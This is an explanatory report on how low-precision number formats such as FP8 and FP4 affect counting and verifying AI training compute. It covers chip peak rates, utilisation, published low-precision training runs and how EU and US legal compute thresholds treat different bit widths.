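# Verifying declared AI compute when chips can run in low-precision number formats

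## What is a low-precision mode, and why does it complicate counting compute?

Compute is the amount of arithmetic used to build or run an AI system. According to NVIDIA, whose graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most widely used AI chips, the vast majority of a neural network's work is multiplying and summing large grids of numbers. Governments use the total amount of compute as a rough proxy for how capable a model may be, because they can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. Some laws impose requirements on models trained with more than a set number of operations, and export controls restrict chips above a set speed. In both cases, one party (the declarer) states a figure that another (the verifier) may want to check.

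A compute figure depends on the number format the chip used, which the figure usually leaves out. Chips can store and multiply numbers at several widths, from 32 bits down to 4, and they generally work faster at smaller widths. A chip has a low-precision mode if it can multiply numbers of 8 bits or fewer at a higher rate than 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA's H100, a standard chip for training large models since 2022, has a peak rate twice as high in 8 bits as in 16. An hour on that chip can therefore represent quite different amounts of arithmetic, depending on the format.

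### How a format stores a number

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign. The exponent bits hold a power of two and set the range between the smallest and largest numbers the format can hold. The mantissa bits hold the digits and set the precision. For example, −6.5 is −1.625 × 2², so its sign is negative, its exponent is 2 and its mantissa encodes the 0.625.

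| Format | Sign / exponent / mantissa bits | Largest value | Nearest value to one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.33333334 |
| TF32 | 1 / 8 / 10 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.33325 |
| BF16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.33398 |
| FP16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 65,504 | 0.33325 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 / 5 / 2 | 57,344 | 0.3125 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 / 4 / 3 | 448 | 0.34375 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 / 2 / 1 | 6 | 0.5 |
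| INT8 | no exponent | 127 × a scaling factor | 0.3307, if 127 stands for 1 |

BF16 keeps the full range of FP32 but gives up most of its digits. FP16 has more precision than BF16 but a smaller range. The name TF32 is misleading, because the chip reads ordinary 32-bit numbers from memory but multiplies them with only 10 mantissa bits, so it uses only 19 of the 32 bits (NVIDIA, 2020). NVIDIA (2022) introduced two variants of FP8 with the H100, one with more range and one with more precision.

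A 4-bit format has only sixteen bit patterns, and FP4 uses them to represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. INT8 has no exponent and represents 256 evenly spaced whole numbers. Formats this narrow work only with a scaling factor, a shared multiplier that brings a group of numbers into the range the format can hold. According to the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood, the newer B200 chip handles scaling in hardware for groups of 32 values in MXFP8 and MXFP4, and 16 in NVIDIA's NVFP4. The H100 supports FP8 but has no hardware for scaling such small groups, so software has to do it.

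### Why narrower numbers run faster

A multiplier circuit does long multiplication. FP32 has 24 significant binary digits, including a leading 1 that isn't stored, so one multiplication takes 24 × 24 = 576 single-digit products. BF16 takes 64, and the E4M3 kind of FP8 takes 16. A narrower multiplier takes up less silicon, and the same wires and memory carry more numbers at a time. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), 16-bit arithmetic is generally faster than 32-bit, needs less chip area and uses half the memory. Halving the width of the format usually doubles the speed. This is a smaller gain than the multiplier alone would suggest, largely because the data still has to reach it.

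For example, NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, has a peak rate (the highest number of operations per second on its datasheet) of 19.5 trillion in FP32, 156 trillion in TF32, 312 trillion in FP16 or BF16, and 624 trillion in INT8. Each figure is the product of a few hardware constants, not a measurement. The A100 has 6,912 ordinary FP32 cores, each of which completes one multiply-add per clock tick. A multiply-add counts as two operations, so at 1.41 billion ticks per second, their combined peak rate is 19.5 trillion operations per second. The chip also has 432 Tensor Cores, circuits that only multiply and add small grids of numbers. Each completes 256 multiply-adds per tick in 16-bit formats, for a combined peak rate of 312 trillion operations per second.

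So the eightfold jump from FP32 to TF32 comes mostly from a change of circuit. The two doublings after it come from the width.

The table gives peak rates, in trillions of operations per second, for the A100 and three successors. The A100 figures come from NVIDIA (2020), and the H100 and B200 figures come from separate pages by Lockwood. The B300 figures are NVIDIA's figures for an eight-chip board, divided by eight.

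| Format | A100 | H100 (SXM) | B200 (HGX) | B300 (HGX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 19.5 | 67 | 75 | 75 |
| TF32 | 156 | 495 | 1,125 | 1,125 |
| FP16 / BF16 | 312 | 989 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| FP8 | none | 1,979 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| INT8 | 624 | 1,979 | 4,500 | about 190 |
| FP4 | none | none | 9,000 | 13,500 |

The B300 figures in the last column don't follow this rule. FP8 and INT8 are both 8 bits wide, yet FP8 runs about 24 times faster on the B300. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, Nvidia reduced the chip's INT8 and 64-bit performance to make its 4-bit arithmetic faster. A declaration therefore has to name the exact format, not just "8-bit". The product name can also be too vague, because the H100 that plugs into a standard server slot has a peak speed about a quarter below that of the SXM version in the table.

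All these rates are dense, meaning that the chip carries out every multiplication. Datasheets often lead with a sparse rate, which is normally twice as high. Since the A100, Tensor Cores have been able to skip zeros in grids where at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, which halves the calculation time. NVIDIA counts the skipped multiplications as though the chip had done them and labels the result "effective". Its H100 product page gives the BF16 rate as 1,979 trillion with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a page about the same chip in the university's cluster, explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity" and that the rate without it is half as high. For the B300 generation, NVIDIA's datasheet gives some rates as a sparse and dense pair and others as a single sparse figure that the reader has to halve. The 4-bit pair doesn't follow the two-to-one ratio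 (18,000 trillion sparse and 13,500 trillion dense per chip).

Dense rates are the right basis for counting training compute. NVIDIA's recipe in 2020 was to train a model densely, then prune it to the sparsity pattern and use the sparse shortcut when running it. The company still described sparse training without loss of accuracy as a research topic.

Mixing number formats can distort estimates of GPU progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise a popular estimate, known as Huang's law, for starting its comparison in FP16 and ending it in FP4. They say the resulting rate of progress is nearly double their own estimate.

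### Quantity, rate and utilisation

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The two are easy to confuse because datasheets write the rate as FLOPS while many papers write the quantity as FLOPs. A training threshold such as the European Union's 10²⁵ FLOP is a quantity, so a chip's rated FLOP/s must be multiplied by time before it can be compared with the threshold. An integer multiplication is not strictly a floating-point operation, but compute accounts commonly include it under the same name.

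A second ambiguity is which operations to count. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) separate the operations that the chip executes from those that the model's algorithm requires. They count the executed ones because they study electricity use, and every executed operation uses energy. They count a multiply-add as two operations in both FP32 and INT8.

The gap between executed and required operations can be large. Training a standard language model requires about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. Developers who are short of memory often discard intermediate results and compute them again later. If they redo the whole prediction step, the chip executes eight operations instead of the required six, a third more, and a developer could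 honestly declare either number.

Chips also run below their peak rates in real work, since they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Utilisation is the achieved number of operations per second divided by the peak rate of a named format. An H100 that achieves 400 trillion operations per second is running at 40% of its dense BF16 peak, 20% of its dense FP8 peak and 10% of its sparse FP8 peak. Multiplying a utilisation of 40% from one source by a peak rate from another can therefore give a result that is wrong by a factor of four if the sources use different peaks.

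### One run, several formats

Training runs usually use mixed precision, in which the large matrix multiplications run in a narrow format and more numerically sensitive steps run in a wider one. Formats are mixed even within a single multiply-add. The H100's Tensor Core multiplies two FP8 numbers and adds the product to a running total in FP32 or FP16. By convention, both the multiplication and the addition are called FP8 operations, after the format of the inputs, although only the multiplication is 8-bit.

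The model's parameters, or weights, need a wider format for a different reason. Training changes each weight in many tiny steps, and a narrow format can round those steps away. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged, however often the chip repeats the step. Developers therefore commonly keep a master copy of the weights in FP32, where the small steps add up, and make a narrower copy for the multiplications. Updating the master copy takes few operations compared with the matrix multiplications, so the compute count depends almost entirely on the format used for those multiplications.

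The format can also vary from layer to layer and from week to week. NVIDIA's software for the H100 automatically chooses FP8 or 16-bit arithmetic for each layer. Lockwood, drawing on a talk at NVIDIA's 2025 developer conference, describes how engineers divide a network into regions that are safe in FP8, regions that need FP16, and steps such as softmax (which turns scores into probabilities) that are safe in neither. If training becomes unstable, they go back to a saved copy and rerun the stretch in higher precision. If that fixes the problem, they move the regions that caused it to a format with finer scaling. A run described as "trained in FP8" can therefore include several formats, as well as repeated stretches that also used compute.

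*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) had already listed mixed precision among the things that make reports of compute hard to compare between organisations. It noted that an 8-bit operation makes different demands on hardware from a 64-bit one, and that a plain count in FLOPS does not capture this difference. It recommended that one or more AI laboratories account for the compute of a single project in great detail and report whether others could do the same.

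### What one chip-hour does to three declarations

The declarations at issue cover the number of operations used to train a model, a chip's rating for export, and the total computing capacity a company or country holds.

In BF16, one H100 running for an hour at 40% utilisation does 989 trillion × 3,600 seconds × 0.4, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. In FP8, it does 2.8 × 10¹⁸ at the same utilisation, though real runs gain less than this doubling. Reaching the training figure of 10²⁵ operations would therefore take about 7 million chip-hours in BF16 and 3.5 million in FP8. On a cluster of 10,000 chips, that is 29 days in BF16 and 15 in FP8.

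Training the same network on the same text takes the same number of operations in any number format, but it takes fewer chip-hours in FP8 than in BF16. If a verifier estimates operations from chip-hours and assumes BF16 when the run used FP8, the estimate will be half the true number. A developer just over a compute threshold would have an obvious reason not to correct that assumption.

When a run mixes formats, a verifier has to know whether a format's declared share is a share of operations or of hours. If 90% of the operations are in FP8 and 10% in BF16, at equal utilisation, the FP8 part takes only about 82% of the time, and a chip-hour yields 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

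A chip is rated before it runs anything, so the only question is which row of the datasheet to use. Under a hypothetical limit of 1,500 trillion operations per second with no format specified, the H100 would be under the limit at its dense BF16 rate and over it at its dense FP8 rate. The US metric, Total Processing Performance, multiplies the rate by the format's bit length, which gives both formats about the same score.

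The total capacity an owner declares also depends on which format's rate is counted. NVIDIA (2024) advertised its DGX B200, a server with eight B200s, as delivering 72 petaFLOP/s (thousand trillion operations per second) for training and 144 for inference (running a finished model). According to NVIDIA (2026), 144 is the sparse FP4 rate, and 72 is both the sparse FP8 rate and the dense FP4 rate. The dense FP8 rate is 36, and the dense BF16 rate, the conservative figure for training, is 18. The owner of a thousand such servers could therefore declare as little as 18 or as much as 144 exaFLOP/s (million trillion operations per second) and cite a datasheet for either figure.

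Agreeing on a single format would make inventories comparable, but the choice of format would still affect whose inventory counts as larger. A thousand B300s have the same capacity as a thousand B200s in BF16, 50% more in dense FP4, and about one twenty-fourth as much in INT8.

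## How much training is done in low precision, and what does it gain?

Developers now do most of the arithmetic for some very large models in 8 or 4 bits, but the speedup is much smaller than the increase in the chips' peak rates. NVIDIA measured 4-bit training at 1.59 times the speed of BF16 training on a chip whose 4-bit peak rate is four times its BF16 peak rate. It is harder to tell how common low-precision training is across the industry, because many leading developers don't publish the format they train in.

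### Keeping narrow formats stable

The accuracy of an FP4 number depends on the scaling factor it shares with its neighbours. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) sets out a recipe that the company has since used for much larger models. For each block of 16 numbers, the software picks a factor that scales the largest one to 6, the top of FP4's range. If the largest is 0.24, the factor is 0.04. A neighbour of 0.11 divided by this factor is 2.75, which rounds to 3, and multiplying by the factor again gives 0.12. But if the block also contained a 2.4, the factor would have to be 0.4. Then 0.11 and 0.24 would both become 0.2, and anything under 0.1 would become zero.

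With smaller blocks, an outlier reduces the precision of fewer numbers. The MXFP4 format uses blocks of 32 numbers and allows only powers of two as factors. In the first example, it would round the factor up from 0.04 to 0.0625, so the largest number would become 3.84 and the format's top value would go unused. NVFP4 stores each block's factor in FP8, which has finer steps, and adds one FP32 factor for the whole grid. Because the factors also take up space, *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts NVFP4 at about 4.5 bits per value and MXFP4 at about 4.25.

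The Chinese developer DeepSeek had already used fine-grained scaling in 8 bits for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), each scaling factor covers a strip of 128 activations (the network's intermediate results) or a square of 128 × 128 weights. Doing this rescaling in software takes extra time on H100-generation chips. DeepSeek also had to add up the products in higher precision, because Tensor Cores of that generation keep too few digits in an FP8 running total to train large models stably.

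Ordinary rounding can erase small gradients, the corrections that training computes for each weight. A gradient that is 0.1 after scaling would round to 0 every time, so the correction would never reach the weight. Stochastic rounding instead picks one of the two neighbouring values in the format at random, with better odds for the nearer one. It rounds 0.1 to 0.5 a fifth of the time and to 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.1. NVIDIA uses it only for gradients. In the prediction step, the extra noise makes the results worse.

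NVIDIA's recipe also includes a random Hadamard transform, which spreads each outlier across a group of 16 numbers. It flips some signs at random, then replaces the 16 numbers with 16 scaled sums and differences of all of them. A single 8 among fifteen zeros becomes sixteen values of 2 or −2, which FP4 can hold exactly. The software applies the same transform to both inputs of a multiplication, so the transforms cancel out in the product. NVIDIA uses it only to compute the weights' gradients. A formula based on model size leaves out the transform's operations, but there are only 16 multiply-adds per number, compared with thousands in the multiplication that follows.

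Even with all of this, NVIDIA found that training diverged (the model's errors rose and kept rising) when every linear layer ran in FP4. Linear layers multiply activations by a grid of weights. In a 12-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA left 16% of the linear layers in BF16, most of them near the end of the network. It also kept the embeddings, the softmax and the multiplications in attention in BF16 or FP32.

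*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much each measure contributes in small models. It compares their loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next token. With NVIDIA's recipe and an added correction for outliers, the loss was 0.59% higher than in BF16. The gap grew to 0.66% without stochastic rounding, to 0.73% without the Hadamard transform and to 0.91% when the last four layers also ran in FP4.

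Developers haven't settled on one recipe. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a run that kept even its first and last layers in NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens, then switched to BF16 on a schedule that ended at 6 trillion. Someone could fairly call this a 4-bit run, although it processed about a quarter of its tokens in 16 bits.

### The main runs

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, it was the first open-source large model trained in FP8. DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller models, with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, and found that FP8 was less than 0.25% worse than BF16. Applying this result to the full model is therefore an extrapolation.

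*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* gives a cleaner comparison, because NVIDIA trained the same 12-billion-parameter model twice on the same 10 trillion tokens, once in 4-bit NVFP4 and once in 8-bit FP8. The NVFP4 model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. The two models' test scores were close. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. On coding tests, the NVFP4 model averaged 56.7% and the FP8 model 59.5%, a gap NVIDIA suspects may be noise.

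The largest publicly known 4-bit pretraining run produced Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4, the company's 4-bit format. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026) describes this as the largest stable and accurate NVFP4 run to NVIDIA's knowledge. A closed lab could have done a larger run without announcing it.

To compare 4-bit training with BF16, NVIDIA took saved copies of Nemotron 3 Ultra at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched them entirely to BF16 and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. At first, the 4-bit run's loss was between 0.25% and 0.28% higher than that of these branches. By the end, the gaps were 0.33%, 0.34% and 0.03%. The last figure is weaker evidence that 4-bit training matches BF16, because by then training was diverging in both formats and the two losses were rising together.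 A more basic weakness is that NVIDIA didn't train a second copy in BF16 from the start. Every branch began with weights that had already been through trillions of tokens of 4-bit training, so the test can't show how good the model would have been if it had been trained in BF16 throughout.

| Run | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Main format | Comparison | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671bn (37bn) | 14.8tn | FP8 | BF16, on two smaller models | under 0.25% |
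| NVIDIA 12B | 12bn | 10tn | NVFP4 | FP8, full run | under 1%, then just over 1.5% |
| NVIDIA 8B | 8bn | 1tn | NVFP4 | BF16, full run | about 1.5% |
| NVIDIA 8B | 8bn | 1tn | MXFP4 | BF16, full run | about 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550bn (55bn) | 20tn | NVFP4 | BF16, three short branches | 0.03% to 0.34% |

The largest models in the table have the smallest gaps, but those gaps come from the weakest comparisons. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (October 2026) compares recipes on medium-sized models and leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs.

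Training of Nemotron 3 Ultra diverged twice. NVIDIA traced the first divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, to adding up some gradients in BF16 instead of FP32 to save time, which lost the smallest contributions. Restoring an earlier copy of the model and returning to FP32 fixed it. NVIDIA never found the cause of the second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 didn't help, so the 4-bit arithmetic is not the obvious cause. NVIDIA restored the copy from 15 trillion tokens, started lowering the learning rate (the size of each training step) early and shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens. That total excludes the roughly 1 trillion tokens discarded in the second rollback, equal to about 5% of the run, and those discarded in the first.

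### How much faster training runs

NVIDIA has published measured training throughput for several formats in a post on its developer site. The post names the B200 as the hardware for the experiments, but the throughput table does not. The utilisation column below shows each measurement as a share of the B200's dense peak rate in the same format, which is 2,250 trillion operations per second for BF16.

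| Format | Measured rate per GPU (trillion operations per second) | Speed relative to BF16 | Peak rate relative to BF16 | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1,165 | 1 | 1 | 52% |
| MXFP8 | 1,540 | 1.32 | 2 | 34% |
| NVFP4 | 1,850 | 1.59 | 4 | 21% |

These figures come from the chip's vendor, which also promotes the formats, yet they are still well short of the peak ratios. A simple model would explain the shortfall if the multiplications moved to a narrower format took up half the time of the BF16 run and everything else took as long as before. Making that half twice as fast gives an overall speedup of 1.33 times, and making it four times as fast gives 1.6 times, both very close to the measurements. Under these assumptions, even an infinitely fast format could only double the speed of the run.

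The other half would include the layers left in BF16, the attention arithmetic, the conversion of numbers into the narrow format and the time chips spend waiting for data. The match may be partly luck, because the NVFP4 run also benefited from lower memory use, which let each chip process batches twice as large.

Gains elsewhere vary widely. *Dory1.0-4B* reports that its NVFP4 recipe was only about 20% faster end to end than BF16. Huang and colleagues, writing on an NVIDIA research site, say that pretraining Llama 3.1 405B, a far larger model, was about 1.9 times as fast in NVFP4 as in FP8. Larger models may well gain more, because they spend more of their time on large multiplications. But Huang and colleagues label their comparison for running models as "same-hardware" and don't label the training comparison that way, so part of the training gain may come from a newer chip.

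These measurements suggest that a wrong guess about the number format causes a smaller error in a verifier's compute estimate than the doublings in peak speed on the datasheet imply. A verifier who assumed the BF16 rate for a run like NVIDIA's would undercount operations by 24% if the run used MXFP8 and by 37% if it used NVFP4. Knowing the format doesn't help much if the verifier then assumes a utilisation typical of BF16. For example, assuming 40% of the FP4 peak would give 3,600 trillion operations per second, nearly twice the measured rate.

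Speed also overstates the benefit if the narrow format leaves the model slightly worse. In NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter runs, MXFP4's loss finished about one percentage point further behind BF16's than NVFP4's did, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. At that rate, closing NVFP4's 1.5% gap with BF16 would take nearly 60% more tokens and cancel out the 1.59-fold gain in speed. This is a crude extrapolation from one small model, and NVIDIA found a remedy that takes less compute, switching to BF16 for the last stretch of training. The much smaller gaps in the Nemotron 3 Ultra test would also take far fewer extra tokens to close. Precision scaling laws, which predict loss from model size, data and number of bits, are a more careful way to estimate this trade-off.

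### Low precision outside pretraining

Developers also use 4-bit formats after pretraining, and descriptions of a "4-bit model" often don't distinguish between these uses. The simplest is to quantise a finished model, which means rounding its weights to a narrower format so that it takes less memory and runs faster. NVIDIA did this with Nemotron 3.5 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the NVFP4 version kept a median of 99.62% of the BF16 version's accuracy across 36 benchmarks, after some extra training to adapt it. It processed 2.43 times as much work in a test of interactive use. This gain comes when running the model and doesn't affect how many operations were used to pretrain it.

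A released model file is poor evidence of the format used in training. NVIDIA published the base version of Nemotron 3 Ultra in BF16, although it pretrained the model in NVFP4. The file's format also doesn't determine the precision at which a chip runs the model. According to an NVIDIA developer post, the quantised version of Nemotron 3 Ultra runs with 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations on Blackwell chips such as the B200. On the older H100 generation, which has no FP4 Tensor Cores, the same file runs with 16-bit activations.

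In quantisation-aware training, the developer rounds the weights during training so that the model adapts to the rounding. DeepSeek did this for DeepSeek-V4, but only in post-training, the stage after pretraining in which a developer teaches the model to follow instructions and reason. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the software rounds most of the model's weights to MXFP4, then expands them to FP8 before the chip multiplies them. The weights have only 4-bit accuracy, but the operations run in FP8, at FP8 speed. DeepSeek adds that on current hardware, multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one has the same peak rate as multiplying two 8-bit numbers.

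Even specialists can get these details wrong. Huang and colleagues write that the largest part of DeepSeek-V4 is "stored and computed in four bits" and say it uses NVFP4's blocks of 16, but DeepSeek's own report specifies MXFP4 with blocks of 32, and FP8 arithmetic in training. Huang and colleagues also describe OpenAI's gpt-oss models, in which quantisation-aware training in MXFP4 covers over 90% of the parameters, allowing the 120-billion-parameter version to fit on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

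Reinforcement learning mixes number formats within a single stage. The model writes many answers, a scoring system grades them, and training then adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. DeepSeek-V4 wrote its answers using real 4-bit weights, which save memory and time, but its weight updates used FP8 multiplications. A compute declaration that gives one format for all of post-training would therefore misstate the format of some of this work.

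The 4-bit arithmetic in research papers may be simulated. The experiments in *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) ran on A800 chips, which belong to the A100 generation and have no mode for 4-bit floating-point numbers. The software rounded numbers to FP4 values, and the chip then multiplied them in a wider format. This was slower than plain BF16 training, so the "FP4" run used 32 chips and the BF16 run used 16. An estimate of operations based on the paper's format, its chip count and an FP4 peak rate would be far off.

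### How far low-precision training has spread

The best data on adoption come from Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025). Epoch AI, a research organisation, searched technical reports and code for the formats used to train 837 notable models released since 2008. FP16 and BF16 each gained early users within two years, reached half of new models in about the third year and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same path, it could be standard by around 2028. Epoch AI thought 4-bit training might come later, with stability still a challenge.

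Some developers have moved faster. In September 2025, NVIDIA described FP8 training as widely adopted, and within nine months it had published a 20-trillion-token run in NVFP4. DeepSeek seems to have stayed with 8 bits for pretraining. Its DeepSeek-V4 report refers to an "existing FP8 training framework", though in the discussion of post-training. The 2028 date for FP8 therefore looks plausible, or perhaps late for the largest models, and the caution about 4-bit training is already out of date at NVIDIA.

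NVIDIA also designs the chips and the formats, so it has more reason than most developers to adopt them early. Epoch AI found that early adopters of a new format tended to be near the frontier, often in the top tenth of models by compute for their year, so DeepSeek's and NVIDIA's use of these formats may be an early sign of wider use. But two developers are too few to establish what share of training now runs in 8 or 4 bits.

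Epoch AI's count stops in May 2025. Epoch could identify the format for only 272 of the 837 models, about a third, and many high-profile recent models are among those missing. It also counts a mixed-precision run under the narrower format, so its adoption figures are shares of models, not of operations. The automated classification seems reliable, since it was wrong on 8 of the 194 hand-labelled entries used to check it.

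The public training runs are already close to the sizes that matter for regulation. At six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-V3 and 6.6 × 10²⁴ for Nemotron 3 Ultra. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, has 49 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 3% below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, not counting attention arithmetic or post-training.

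## Do legal training thresholds count an 8-bit operation like a 16-bit one?

Under the European Commission's guidance, every operation counts once, whatever its number format, so a developer can't get under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by training in 8 bits instead of 16. The main American thresholds don't specify a bit width and, read plainly, also count all operations equally. Equal counting makes sense if the format has little effect on what a model can do after a given number of operations. The evidence for that is good for 8-bit training but weaker for 4-bit.

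### The wording of the thresholds

Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute, "measured in floating point operations", exceeds 10²⁵. The company that puts the model on the market must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, which has the same figure and doesn't mention a number format. The Commission can also bring a model under these duties by designating it on other evidence.

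Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that it left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

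The Act's definition of a floating-point operation, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, covers any "mathematical operation or assignment" involving numbers that computers typically store as an integer of fixed precision scaled by an exponent. It sets no minimum number of bits, so FP4 fits as well as FP32. INT8 has no exponent of its own, so on a literal reading an INT8 multiplication isn't a floating-point operation. A lawyer could argue that INT8 training needs a scaling factor, and that an integer with a power-of-two scaling factor is an integer scaled by an exponent. Literal readings of this definition are of limited use anyway, because "assignment" would include every time the chip stores a number, which the usual formula for training compute ignores.

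US texts avoid the INT8 problem by counting both integer and floating-point operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A forum user, academia_hack, quoted the phrase in *What's with floating point operations and AI regulations?* and asked what it meant. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 reused the phrase and the 10²⁶ threshold in its definition of a frontier model.

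| Text | Training threshold | Kind of operation named | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10²⁵ | floating-point | enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | integer or floating-point | revoked in January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | integer or floating-point | in force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | integer or floating-point | takes effect in January 2027 |
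| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10²⁶, set by decree | floating-point | in force since January 2026 |

The revoked order also set a speed threshold, and its failure to specify a number format mattered more there. The threshold covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second. A cluster would need about 101,000 H100s to reach that figure at the chip's dense BF16 rate, but about 50,500 at its dense FP8 or INT8 rate. Counting all operations equally doesn't settle which count applies, because the order didn't say which peak rate to use.

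### What the Commission's guidelines add

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the providers' duties began to apply. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement.

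In an annex on estimating training compute, the European Commission (2025) says that all operations should be "counted equally, independently of floating-point precision", whichever estimation method the provider uses. The rule also applies to the lower figure of 10²³ operations, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. The annex doesn't mention integer formats, though "all operations" would naturally include them. The omission may not matter much for runs on NVIDIA's newest chips, since the B300 is so slow in INT8 that few developers would choose to train in that format.

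Other parts of the annex determine which low-precision work goes into the total. Providers may leave out the recomputation of intermediate results to save memory, so they can declare six operations per parameter per token even if the chips executed eight. But if a model trains on generated text that isn't publicly accessible, the provider should count the operations used to generate it, including any samples it threw away. Developers often generate text in a narrower format than they train in, as DeepSeek did with 4-bit weights for DeepSeek-V4, and these operations also count in full.

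This could decide whether a model is above or below the threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining was 3% short of it. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 98 billion for this model. Generating about 3 trillion tokens of private synthetic text would use up the remaining 3%, whatever number format the model ran in. So would training on about 1 trillion more tokens.

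The annex is less clear about repeated stretches of training, which low-precision runs may need when they become unstable. The general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. NVIDIA discarded about a trillion tokens' worth of Nemotron 3 Ultra's training, or about 3.3 × 10²³ operations, and went back to a saved copy. The discarded training contributed nothing to the final weights, so a provider would have a fair case for leaving it out. An estimate based on chip-hours would include it unless someone subtracted it.

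### The same run in BF16 and FP8

At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 16,384 H100s, each with a BF16 peak of 990 trillion operations per second, does 16,384 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. It reaches 10²⁵ operations in about 1.54 million seconds, or 18 days. If switching to FP8 made the run 1.33 times as fast, close to the gain NVIDIA measured for its 8-bit format, the cluster would reach 10²⁵ in a little over 13 days.

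Training a model in lower precision doesn't change the number of operations. Multiplying an m × k grid of numbers by a k × n grid takes m × n × k multiplications and about as many additions. The grid sizes depend on the network's design and the amount of text, not on the bit width. The standard formula, which multiplies parameters by training tokens by six, doesn't include bit width either. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens takes 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the EU threshold, whether it is trained in FP32, BF16, FP8 or FP4.

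The format comes back in when someone works from the hardware. The Commission's formula multiplies the number of chips by the time in seconds, the peak rate and the utilisation. It tells providers how to average the peak rates of different kinds of chip, but not which peak to use for one chip with several formats. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), are more exact here. They define the peak as the theoretical maximum "for the specific numerical format used". The utilisation also has to belong to that format, as the 13-day FP8 run shows:

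| Peak rate used (trillion operations per second) | Utilisation used | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| 990 (BF16) | 40% | 7.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,980 (FP8) | 40% | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,980 (FP8) | 26.6% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |

Only the last row is correct. Doubling the peak rate made the run 1.33 times as fast, so the share of the peak that the chips achieved must have fallen from 40% to 26.6%. The first row would put the run well below the threshold, and the second well above it.

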